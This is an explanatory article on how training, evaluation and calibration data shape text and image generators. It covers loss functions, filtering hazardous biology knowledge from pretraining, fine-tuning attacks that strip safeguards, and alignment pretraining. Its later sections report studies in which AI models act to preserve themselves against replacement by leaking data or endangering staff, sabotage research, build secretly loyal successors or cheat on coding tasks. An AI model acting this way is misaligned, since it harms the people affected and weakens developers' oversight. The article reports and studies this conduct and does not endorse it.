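# How training, evaluation and calibration data shape text and image generators such as ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion

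## How text and image generators learn from data

ChatGPT is an online service from the American company OpenAI that writes replies to users' messages. Stable Diffusion is an image generator that turns a written description into a picture. The companies Stability AI and Runway released its first version in August 2022 with researchers at LMU Munich. Each system is built around a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, and code that combines them with the user's input. The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them in small steps until the network's output resembles the examples in a dataset.

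Programmers write the rule for adjusting a model's weights, but the weights' final values depend mostly on the training examples. The *data pipeline* is the process by which developers collect, filter and label data, then use it to build, choose and adjust a model. It involves several datasets, which serve different purposes.

### Predicting the next token

A text generator takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", where "right", "around" and "back" would all fit. The draw is random, so the same question can produce different answers.

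During training, the program runs the same prediction on existing text and compares it with the token that really came next. The penalty at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ tokens, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ is the weights. A probability of 1 for the right token gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program then computes the *gradient*, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight increased, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the loss.

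The formula has no term for truth, politeness or usefulness. Whatever the text does, the model gets a lower loss by predicting it. Suppose a toy corpus contains the words "The nurse was late because" 100 times, and the next word is "she" 80 times and "he" 20 times. If the model gives "she" the probability $p$ and "he" the rest, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$, where it equals 0.50. A model that splits its bets evenly pays 0.69. One that is nearly certain of "she", at 0.99, pays 0.93, because the rare "he" sentences become so expensive.

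Each "she" sentence pulls the prediction, $p$, up with a force of $1-p$, and each "he" sentence pulls it down with a force of $p$. These forces act on the raw score that the network converts into a probability. At 0.8 they cancel, because the 80 "she" sentences pull up with a total force of 80 × 0.2 = 16 and the 20 "he" sentences pull down with 20 × 0.8 = 16. Adding 60 "he" sentences raises the downward force at 0.8 to 64, so training lowers the prediction until it reaches 0.5. Deleting 60 "she" sentences from the original corpus would have the same result, and neither change requires editing the code.

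In a real model, the same weights serve every sentence, so the 60 additions would also change predictions about doctors, teachers and missed trains. Most sentences in a real corpus occur only once, so the model has to rely on similar ones. GenLaw, a group of researchers on generative AI and law, made both points in an explainer written when LAION-5B was still the standard open image dataset. Dataset choices directly shape what a model produces, but the people who make them mostly don't know in detail how, because a separate training run for each choice would cost too much.

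The toy corpus also helps in assessing OpenAI's claim, in the same help article, that its models "do not store or retain copies" of their training data. The weights are not a folder of documents, but if a passage occurs many times and always continues the same way, the loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of 1, which means reciting it. GenLaw lists contact details, software access keys and text from copyrighted books among the things that generative models have reproduced, and OpenAI removes duplicates from its data to reduce this risk.

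### Removing noise from an image

An image has no next word, so image generators need another exercise. Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*, and the version of the exercise that made such models practical comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. The training program takes a training image $x_0$, picks a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random static $\epsilon$:

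$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the settings in the paper, the image enters the final mixture at about 0.6 percent of its original strength. The network receives the mixture and has to estimate the static. In a text-to-image model it receives the caption $c$ as well, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate, averaged over images, steps and draws of noise:

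$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Ho and colleagues did not use captions. Stable Diffusion passes them through a text encoder, a network that turns words into numbers, and runs the whole process on a compressed version of the image to reduce computation. To generate a new picture, the system starts from random noise, subtracts a little of the noise it estimates, and repeats. The 2020 models needed 1,000 passes. Microsoft's generator in *Lens* (2026) needs 20, and a faster variant needs 4.

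It might look as if such a network learns about static rather than pictures, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) does compare it to a "noise detective". But anyone who has the mixture and knows the noise can solve for the picture. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) uses this to show that a smaller error on the noise means a smaller error on the clean training image. If $\hat\epsilon$ is the estimated noise and $\hat x_0$ the picture that it implies, then

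$$\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon\rVert^2 = \frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert x_0 - \hat x_0\rVert^2$$

and the fraction depends only on the step. So the training picture is the answer key, just as the next word is for text. (The two targets are not quite interchangeable in practice: Ho and colleagues got worse samples early on when the network predicted the picture directly.)

The nurse example also applies to images if 100 training pictures have the caption "a nurse" and 80 of them show women. When the input is almost pure static, the guess with the lowest squared error is the average of all 100 pictures, a blur that is four-fifths women. As the static thins, fewer of the 100 pictures fit the input, and the best guess becomes sharper. A system that estimated the noise perfectly would end on a picture of a woman about 80 times in 100, but it would only produce copies of its training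 pictures. Real networks draw new pictures because their estimates are imperfect. Products drift from the 80 percent partly because of these imperfect estimates and partly because most have a guidance setting that ties the picture more closely to the prompt but reduces variety.

Newer generators, such as Tencent's in *WeLM-Image* (2026), use *flow matching*. The mixture lies on a straight line between image and noise, $(1-t)z + t\epsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction of that line, $\epsilon - z$, which still depends on the training image $z$. WeLM-Image trains one network on both text and images, and its total loss is the sum of the flow-matching loss, 0.25 times the text cross-entropy, and a small technical term.

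### From random weights to a product

Developers train a model in several stages. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes each stage as solving the same optimisation problem with a different loss and dataset. For text, one of the fullest public accounts is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models along with their pretraining data, training code and 380 intermediate checkpoints.

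K2, the largest of the six, began with *pretraining* on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, including about 10 trillion tokens of *synthetic data*, which is training data that a model wrote. Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and uses most of the computation. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, claims that pretraining data determines the upper bound of what a model can do, which is probably too strong now that so much new material arrives later. K2's *midtraining* used another 1.9 trillion tokens and the same next-token loss, but the data was more carefully selected and consisted of long documents, worked reasoning, code, and records of AI agents carrying out tasks.

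Pretraining produces a *base model*, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains is generally not yet fit for practical use. A base model continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. *Post-training* covers everything that turns it into an assistant. It usually starts with *demonstration data*, examples of good answers for the model to imitate under the same cross-entropy loss. Next comes *preference data*, records of which of two outputs a rater judged better. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) follows this order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that preference data is used because tone or harmlessness is hard to pin down as one correct answer, and comparing two answers is easier than writing a perfect one.

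Reinforcement learning uses no target text. The model writes its own answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a *reward model* (a second network that developers train on preference data) or an automatic check, such as running a program's tests.

The K2 team changed the order. It trained five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, one each for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction-following, and merged their weights into a single model. Tests on the merged model exposed gaps, for instance with agent software whose format was unfamiliar, so the team used a last round of 330 billion tokens of demonstrations to repair them. Extended training on long tasks makes small models prone to repeating themselves endlessly, so the team gave two of the smaller models a further short stage of training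 on preference pairs drawn from the models' own repetitive output.

Reinforcement learning makes a model less dependent on human writing, since the model trains on its own output. The model still depends on data, because people supply the tasks and the standard of success, or build the programs that do. Changing the tasks or the standard leads to different weights.

OpenAI discloses much less about its own models, though European law has made it publish some figures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training data at more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. Both are the top bracket on the official form, so the true numbers could be far higher. The sources include web crawls, content from partners, material commissioned from professionals, synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and conversations from ChatGPT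 users who have not opted out. GPT-6 Astra produces only text, but it was trained on images so that it can interpret pictures.

Image generators go through similar stages in a similar order, with resolution rising along the way. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes 700,000 steps of pretraining on images of at most 512 pixels a side, followed by 250,000 steps at up to 2,048 pixels, which serve as midtraining. The team then fine-tunes the model for 10,000 steps on images that passed strict filters and a manual selection. After that, it uses reinforcement learning with several reward models, which it built from human preferences about qualities such as beauty, match with the prompt and the look of faces.

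Much of the preparatory work consists of discarding images. Tencent's team started with about 5 billion and kept 0.6 billion, roughly one in eight. Stable Diffusion used a cruder filter in 2022. Its last rounds of training used only images that an automatic predictor of human taste scored at least 5 out of 10.

Developers can evaluate at any stage. Before its main training run, the K2 team chose its mixture of pretraining sources by predicting the test scores each mixture would reach at full scale. The predictions rest on smaller experiments, which partly answers GenLaw's complaint about cost. Calibration comes near the end, when developers fit the settings around a finished network. For example, they may compress the model by storing each weight with fewer digits, and many methods for this use a small sample of data to decide what to round and how. After release, developers use the product's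 failures to improve it. The Qwen team's system automatically sorts failed images by cause. If the failure comes from missing knowledge, the system gathers more training examples of that kind. If it comes from a misinterpreted prompt, the system adjusts the tool that rewrites prompts. Other failures lead to changes in the reward.

### Three jobs for data

The grouping of datasets into training, evaluation and calibration comes from a 2023 essay by the researcher Nick Vincent about systems that rely on some combination of the three, such as ChatGPT and Stable Diffusion. He did not define calibration. Engineers use the word for several related things, which a single definition can cover.

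*Training data* is data from which the training program computes a model's weights, using gradients. *Evaluation data* is data that developers use to score a finished or half-finished model. They use the scores to choose which version to keep and whether to release any version. *Calibration data* is a usually small set that developers use after training to fit a threshold, a confidence scale or a compressed version of the model.

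None of these definitions depends on what the data contains. Suppose a company has 10,000 chatbot conversations, each rated good or bad, and shuffles them so that any part resembles any other. It fine-tunes a model on 8,000 of them to write answers like the good ones and to score each draft for how likely a rater would be to approve it. This may change every weight in the model. The company uses another 1,500 conversations to compare three finished candidate models, and keeps the one that most reliably scores good answers above bad ones. This step changes no weights. The company uses the last 500 to set a cut-off score, below which the product will hold back a draft. It picks the level that lets through 95 percent of the good answers in those 500. The cut-off changes the behaviour users see without changing the model itself.

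The split also changes how much a single record counts. If 50 of the 8,000 training examples are marked wrongly, they make up 0.6 percent of the set, and training will largely average them out. Among the 1,500 examples used to choose between candidates, 50 errors make up 3.3 percent, enough to change which candidate wins if the scores are close. Among the 500 used to set the cut-off, they make up 10 percent. But the cut-off only affects which drafts get through, while the training examples shape every draft.

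OpenAI uses the same kind of material for both training and testing. Conversations from ChatGPT can become training data, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety test whose conversations represent hard cases from real use, where earlier models had not yet given ideal answers. A user can't tell from the text of a conversation alone whether the company used it for training or testing.

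In practice, data's different roles overlap. The K2 team chose its pretraining mixture by predicted test scores, so evaluation data influenced the weights indirectly, through the choice of training data. Filters can have a similar indirect effect. The Lens team discarded every image that scored below 3 on an automatic scale of visual appeal. The network that assigns such scores is itself trained on data, which therefore affects what the image generator learns from.

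All of this bears on *alignment*, a term with many uses in the field. A workable definition is behaviour that fits what a specified group of people want. The group has to be specified because different people want different things. A historian who studies old novels might want the nurse sentence completed with "she" at 0.8, to match the novels, while a hospital that drafts job adverts might want 0.5. Training with cross-entropy loss favours whichever figure is closer to the proportion in the corpus. OpenAI's system card reports on alignment largely in terms of whether the model respects security boundaries and keeps to authorised tasks, which the company and its customers want. Vincent's essay focuses instead on the people who supply the data, and measures alignment by how far they know where their data goes, can reason about its effects and can redirect it.

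## Removing material from the text a model is pretrained on

Deleting 60 sentences from the toy corpus about the nurse changed the model's prediction. *Filtering* is removing items from a real corpus before training. Developers usually do this with a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. Many filters remove spam, duplicates and broken pages. Others are for safety, such as those that remove text about the biology behind weapons so that a model doesn't learn it.

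The usual alternative is to pretrain on everything and then teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone who can download them can train the refusals away. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are consistently enough to undo existing defences. It examines whether a model is harder to fine-tune for dangerous uses if the material was left out of its pretraining data.

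### From a labelled sample to a filtered corpus

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of documents, so developers label a sample and train a low-compute classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier scores each document, and the developers drop those that score above a threshold they choose. A lower threshold catches more of the unwanted text but also discards more of the text they want to keep.

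O'Brien and colleagues reduced the computation further by running a keyword test before the classifier. A language model extracted the key terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on risky biology. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents passed the test and needed no further check. A classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents reviewed the rest, using 0.83 percent as much computation as pretraining the language model itself.

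The team trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on the unfiltered corpus. For a second, the team filtered with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A third had the same pretraining filter, but in midtraining the team also used the classifier, which kept nearly half of the documents that the keyword list had flagged.

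It was hard to measure what the models didn't know, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original four-option biology test. The team threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version, and did as well as the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology.

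### Dropping documents or masking tokens

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter pretraining data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared it with removing individual tokens. Their models were too small to show any dangerous skill, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

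The document classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. In a corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, this filter would discard 180,000 tokens, including 90,000 non-medical ones. It would also leave medical phrases in the other documents, since about 77 percent of all documents contained some medical tokens. Lowering the threshold to catch those phrases would discard even more non-medical text.

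Filtering by token requires a label for every token, which no existing dataset provides. Rathi and Radford created these labels with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They selected 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it was next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the text in both directions, because the words on either side show whether a "virus" infects people or computers.

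The filter can act on the flagged tokens in two ways. *Loss masking* leaves them in the text but drops them from the training loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $m_i$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home", the model still reads "inserted the catheter" before it predicts "and went home", but it isn't trained to predict the medical words. *Token removal* also replaces those words with a blank placeholder, so the model never reads them, even as context. This makes the surrounding text less coherent.

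To compare token filtering with document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters at many filtering thresholds, removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. When both methods worsened medical prediction by the same amount, token filtering consistently worsened biology prediction less than document filtering did.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The main experiment covered models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, token removal produced an *effective compute slowdown* of about 7,000-fold on medical text, against about 30-fold for dropping documents. The term has nothing to do with running speed. It compares the filtered model with an unfiltered one that predicts medical text equally badly:

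$$S(C) = \frac{C}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C)$$

$C$ is the computation used to train the filtered model, and $L_f(C)$ is that model's loss on medical text. $C_b$ is the computation at which an unfiltered model has the same loss. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

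The slowdown increased with model size, and a simplified calculation shows why. Loss falls roughly as a power of compute, and filtering makes the exponent smaller. Suppose that, in suitable units, compute $C$ gives a loss of $C^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and $C^{-\beta}$ with it, where $\beta < \alpha$. An unfiltered model then needs only $C_b = C^{\beta/\alpha}$ compute to match the filtered model's loss, so the slowdown is $S = C/C_b = C^{1-\beta/\alpha}$, which grows with $C$.

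The exact figure of 7,000 deserves some caution because it depends on extending a trend line. The paper's experiments spanned two orders of magnitude of compute, so no unfiltered model used anywhere near 7,000 times less compute than the largest filtered one. The figure is also based on loss on medical text, which masking directly interferes with.

Other tests support the same conclusion, though. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering reduced the rate of correct free-text answers to common health questions at least tenfold. When the models were asked how adults usually get botulism, the masked-token model's answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model's answer mentioned food poisoning but got the details wrong.

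Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is close to the filtered subject, and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40 percent of the way through training instead of at the start.

### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times longer than models with the best post-training defences. One of those defences, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

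Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the barrier is still low in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find good data harder to get than computation. The biology dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford found a smaller advantage for document filtering. They measured how much medical text a model needed to get back to the unfiltered model's loss, and compared filtering with *unlearning*, which tries to erase a topic from a finished model. Their largest document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned one, while the model with token removal needed 13 times as many. The two papers used different subjects, model sizes and measures of recovery, so their ratios are hard to compare.

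A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models did well on biology questions, so a search tool could reverse much of the filter's effect. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together. A company that keeps its weights private could benefit from this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

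The team also added false biology documents, written by a language model, to the midtraining data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The team suspects the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

### What developers disclose

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all mentioned filtering harmful content out of pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues complained that none of the developers gave precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was, or how they checked the result.

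Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 501 billion parameters. The company removed near-duplicates, "not safe for work" material and sensitive personal data from the pretraining text. It left filtering for specific harms to future models. On the text-only part of a test of practical virology, Beam answered 52 percent of questions exactly right, compared with 21 percent for human experts. Reflection AI considers the added risk limited relative to similar open models, two of which scored higher on that test.

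The best public evidence on filtering dangerous knowledge comes from models far smaller than those in which the knowledge would matter. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering worked better on larger models, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the classifier misses.

### Whether a model needs to see bad text

A long-standing objection to filtering is that a model may need to have read bad text to recognise it. The evidence comes mostly from work on toxic language, meaning insults, threats and abuse.

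*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reported on 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. The team used an automatic toxicity score to decide which documents to drop. The strictest filter removed 39 percent of the text. Models trained on the rest wrote the least toxic text, but they were also the worst at identifying toxicity, and their average score on question answering fell by 2.7 percent. When the team instead removed the 8 percent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, question answering improved by 1.7 percent.

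Some of the damage may have come simply from having less text. In one of the two corpora that Longpre and colleagues studied, books had more profanity and sexual content than any other source but also scored well on quality. A toxicity filter would remove some of the most useful prose along with the abuse.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the amount of clean text constant. They trained models of about a billion parameters, adding posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to make up as much as 25 percent of the corpus. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including *steering*, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. The table shows how toxic the output was on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100.

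| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data started out more toxic than the clean one but ended up less toxic under every treatment. The difference was tiny with demonstrations and large with steering. Weak steering of the 4chan model beat strong steering of the clean one on this test and did much less harm to general text prediction. The benefit for steering began to shrink once 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little abusive text represents abuse in a way that overlaps with other concepts, so reducing toxicity damages those concepts too. The 4chan models were also trained on more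 text overall, which may account for some of the gain.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) sought a compromise that would keep the information but change how it was presented. They used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages with explanations and context. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The team also added examples of refusals and moral lessons, and tagged passages that were still potentially unsafe. For their model of 1.7 billion parameters, the success rate of attacks fell from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. That drop reflects all of these changes together, so the effect of rewriting alone is unclear.

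Filtering alone did less well. O'Brien and colleagues note that in both of these 2025 projects, filtered models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than unfiltered ones. In their own tests of models from Maini and colleagues, filtering out harmful text did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning.

They suggest that distinguishing knowledge from propensities, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, resolves the conflict with their own results. A laboratory method is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents can leave a gap in the model's knowledge. Being rude takes no special information, and a model can learn the words almost anywhere in its training text.

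Rathi and Radford's experiment on refusals suggests that a model need not understand a subject to refuse to discuss it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals elsewhere. Rathi and Radford think it only had to notice unfamiliar words, whereas a model that judges toxicity has to notice familiar words in an abusive context. However, smaller models with token removal had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for the two.

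The distinction resolves most of the disagreement, but two results don't fit it neatly. Rathi and Radford's document filter also targeted knowledge, but the resulting model learned refusals badly, turning down ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So how developers filter matters as well as which subject they filter. The other result, in the first row of the table, is that filtering reduces toxicity in a model that gets no further treatment. The case for keeping toxic text depends on what the developer will do after pretraining, and on whether the product has to recognise abuse, as a moderation tool does.

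None of these teams used the same method to remove a body of knowledge and a tone from the same corpus. That would be the cleanest test, and it would be especially useful for harms that involve both. A convincing scam email, for instance, requires a few facts about banks and a lot of ordinary polite English, and no filter could remove the polite English without ruining the model.

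## Adding documents about how an AI should behave

In 2026 several teams added documents to training corpora that describe AI systems behaving well. Their hypothesis is that a model learns how "an AI" behaves from the large amount of writing about AI on the web, including research on how AI might go wrong and science fiction in which it often behaves badly. Under this hypothesis, when a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such a character would do and falls back on that prediction in any situation that post-training did not cover.

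Next-token prediction gives some reason to expect this. Suppose a toy corpus contains 100 stories in which an AI finds out that its owners plan to switch it off, and it resists in 70 of them. A base model has the lowest loss when it gives resistance a probability of 0.7, for the same reason that it gave "she" 0.8 in the nurse sentence. Post-training on thousands of polite conversations about recipes and homework may leave the 0.7 almost untouched. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, use the term *alignment prior* for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character. If stories about dangerous AI make that mix worse, the result is *self-fulfilling misalignment*. (Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against what the developer intends, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown.)

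Training a model on a demonstration makes a particular reply more likely after a particular request. A document, such as a news article about an AI that found a security hole and told its supervisors, has no request or reply, so training on it only makes the article's words more likely. For the product to change, training on text about an AI has to affect what the model writes when it is acting as one. The experiments' results differ mostly in how far this happens.

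Anthropic found signs of the fallback in its own Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario about sabotaging cancer research and varied the name of the AI character it played. The model misbehaved much more often when the character had a name other than Claude. Post-training had taught it how Claude behaves, so for any other AI it presumably relied on text from its earlier training. It also misbehaved fairly often as Claude. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the software tools the model had in the scenario.

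### Four versions of a corpus

Tice and colleagues tested the hypothesis directly by training four models from scratch on different corpora. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI, which made up about 9 percent of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens. One set of documents showed AIs doing the wrong thing in high-stakes situations, while the other showed them doing the right thing and explained why they had avoided the alternative. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film synopses.

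The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model has to design its own successor, and can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the model's own values. The team generated synthetic documents for the situations in 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

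| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The team asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time. The unfiltered model chose it slightly less often than that. Adding bad examples raised the rate to just above half, and had no effect on the held-out questions. The evidence that good examples help, at least on this test, is much stronger than the evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm, which comes mostly from the improvement in the filtered model.

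The held-out questions make it unlikely that the model had only memorised particular scenarios. But they were similar to the rest because the same language model wrote all the questions in the same two-option form.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Some of this data concerned safety, mainly people misusing models. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the unfiltered model. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one, much as the models trained on 4chan posts ended up less toxic than those trained on clean data.

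General ability fell modestly on average, with the mean score across seven standard tests dropping from 49 to 45 percent. The drop was larger on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, where the score fell from 66 to 55 percent, not far above chance. The team had the resources for only one training run per corpus, so some of these differences may be due to luck. It also tried adding the good documents only in the last 1 percent of training, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. After post-training, that model was only two percentage points worse on the safety questions than the one trained on the documents throughout, and its mean ability score was 47 percent.

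### A larger model and harder tests

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether the effect survives the heavy reinforcement learning that commercial models go through, and whether it shows up outside multiple-choice questions. The results were mostly negative. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it had released in 2025. It trained one on 230,000 of the good documents from the earlier experiment, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and the third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning.

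On the original two-option questions, the version with the good documents scored best and the one with the bad documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps between versions were smaller than before, and all three scored much better than the 6.9-billion-parameter models. The gaps were even smaller on the held-out questions.

In five of seven chat tests, good and bad documents had about the same effect. The good documents did better in a blackmail scenario, and the bad ones did better on a set of hard questions about human well-being. Both versions of the model did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, for example by writing code for a task it could pass only by cheating, the average scores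 of the three versions did not differ significantly.

The two experiments used the same source of documents but differed in almost everything else.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Amount | About 5.5 billion tokens, mixed into web text | About 340 million tokens, with nothing mixed in |
| Later training | Demonstrations and preference data, some of it on safety | Demonstrations and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training |
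| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Because the first experiment trained models from scratch, it can show that the corpus causes a difference in their starting tendencies. But models of that size can't do the tasks, so the experiment can't show much about how a capable agent would act. OpenAI's experiment shows whether adding one set of documents after a lot of reasoning training changes realistic behaviour. As the company acknowledges, a larger set, or one added earlier, might have worked. The experiment also left out safety training, so it couldn't show whether documents would make such training more effective.

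When the documents were added and how many there were probably don't explain the whole disagreement. The smaller models kept most of the benefit when the documents came late and were few. OpenAI also reproduced the original ranking on the original questions, so its documents did have an effect, but it was smaller on tests further from what the documents described.

### How documents change what fine-tuning teaches

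Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used documents to try to influence what a model learns from demonstrations. They had a language model write many documents discussing a *model spec*, a text in which a developer sets out how its model should behave and, sometimes, why. They then trained a base model on these documents before fine-tuning it on the demonstrations.

In their clearest experiment, the fine-tuning data consisted of chats in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable, accessible things or from favouring American ones. The team wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. It trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on documents about a different spec,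 then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats.

The two models learned different values. The first consistently preferred the more affordable item in subjects the chats never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models that had the documents and ordinary instruction training, but no cheese chats, showed these values more weakly.

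Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives an idealised account of why this works. Let $A$ be the explanation by affordability, $B$ the explanation by patriotism and $D$ the cheese chats:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The chats are equally likely under both explanations, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the chats do not change the relative odds. If the documents have made affordability nine times as likely as patriotism, it is still nine times as likely after a million chats about cheese. The experiment came out as this calculation predicts, although training a neural network does not literally carry it out. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind would not have settled which explanation the model adopted, which shows a limit of demonstrations.

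The team then tried the method on *agentic misalignment*, a set of tests that grew out of Anthropic's research in 2025. The model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may soon be replaced. It could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data or putting an employee in danger. The team wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of simple one-question chats that did not resemble the email tests.

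Combining the documents with fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B, two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fine-tuning without the documents, on answers that included written-out reasoning, left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. With the documents alone, the rates were much higher than with both methods together.

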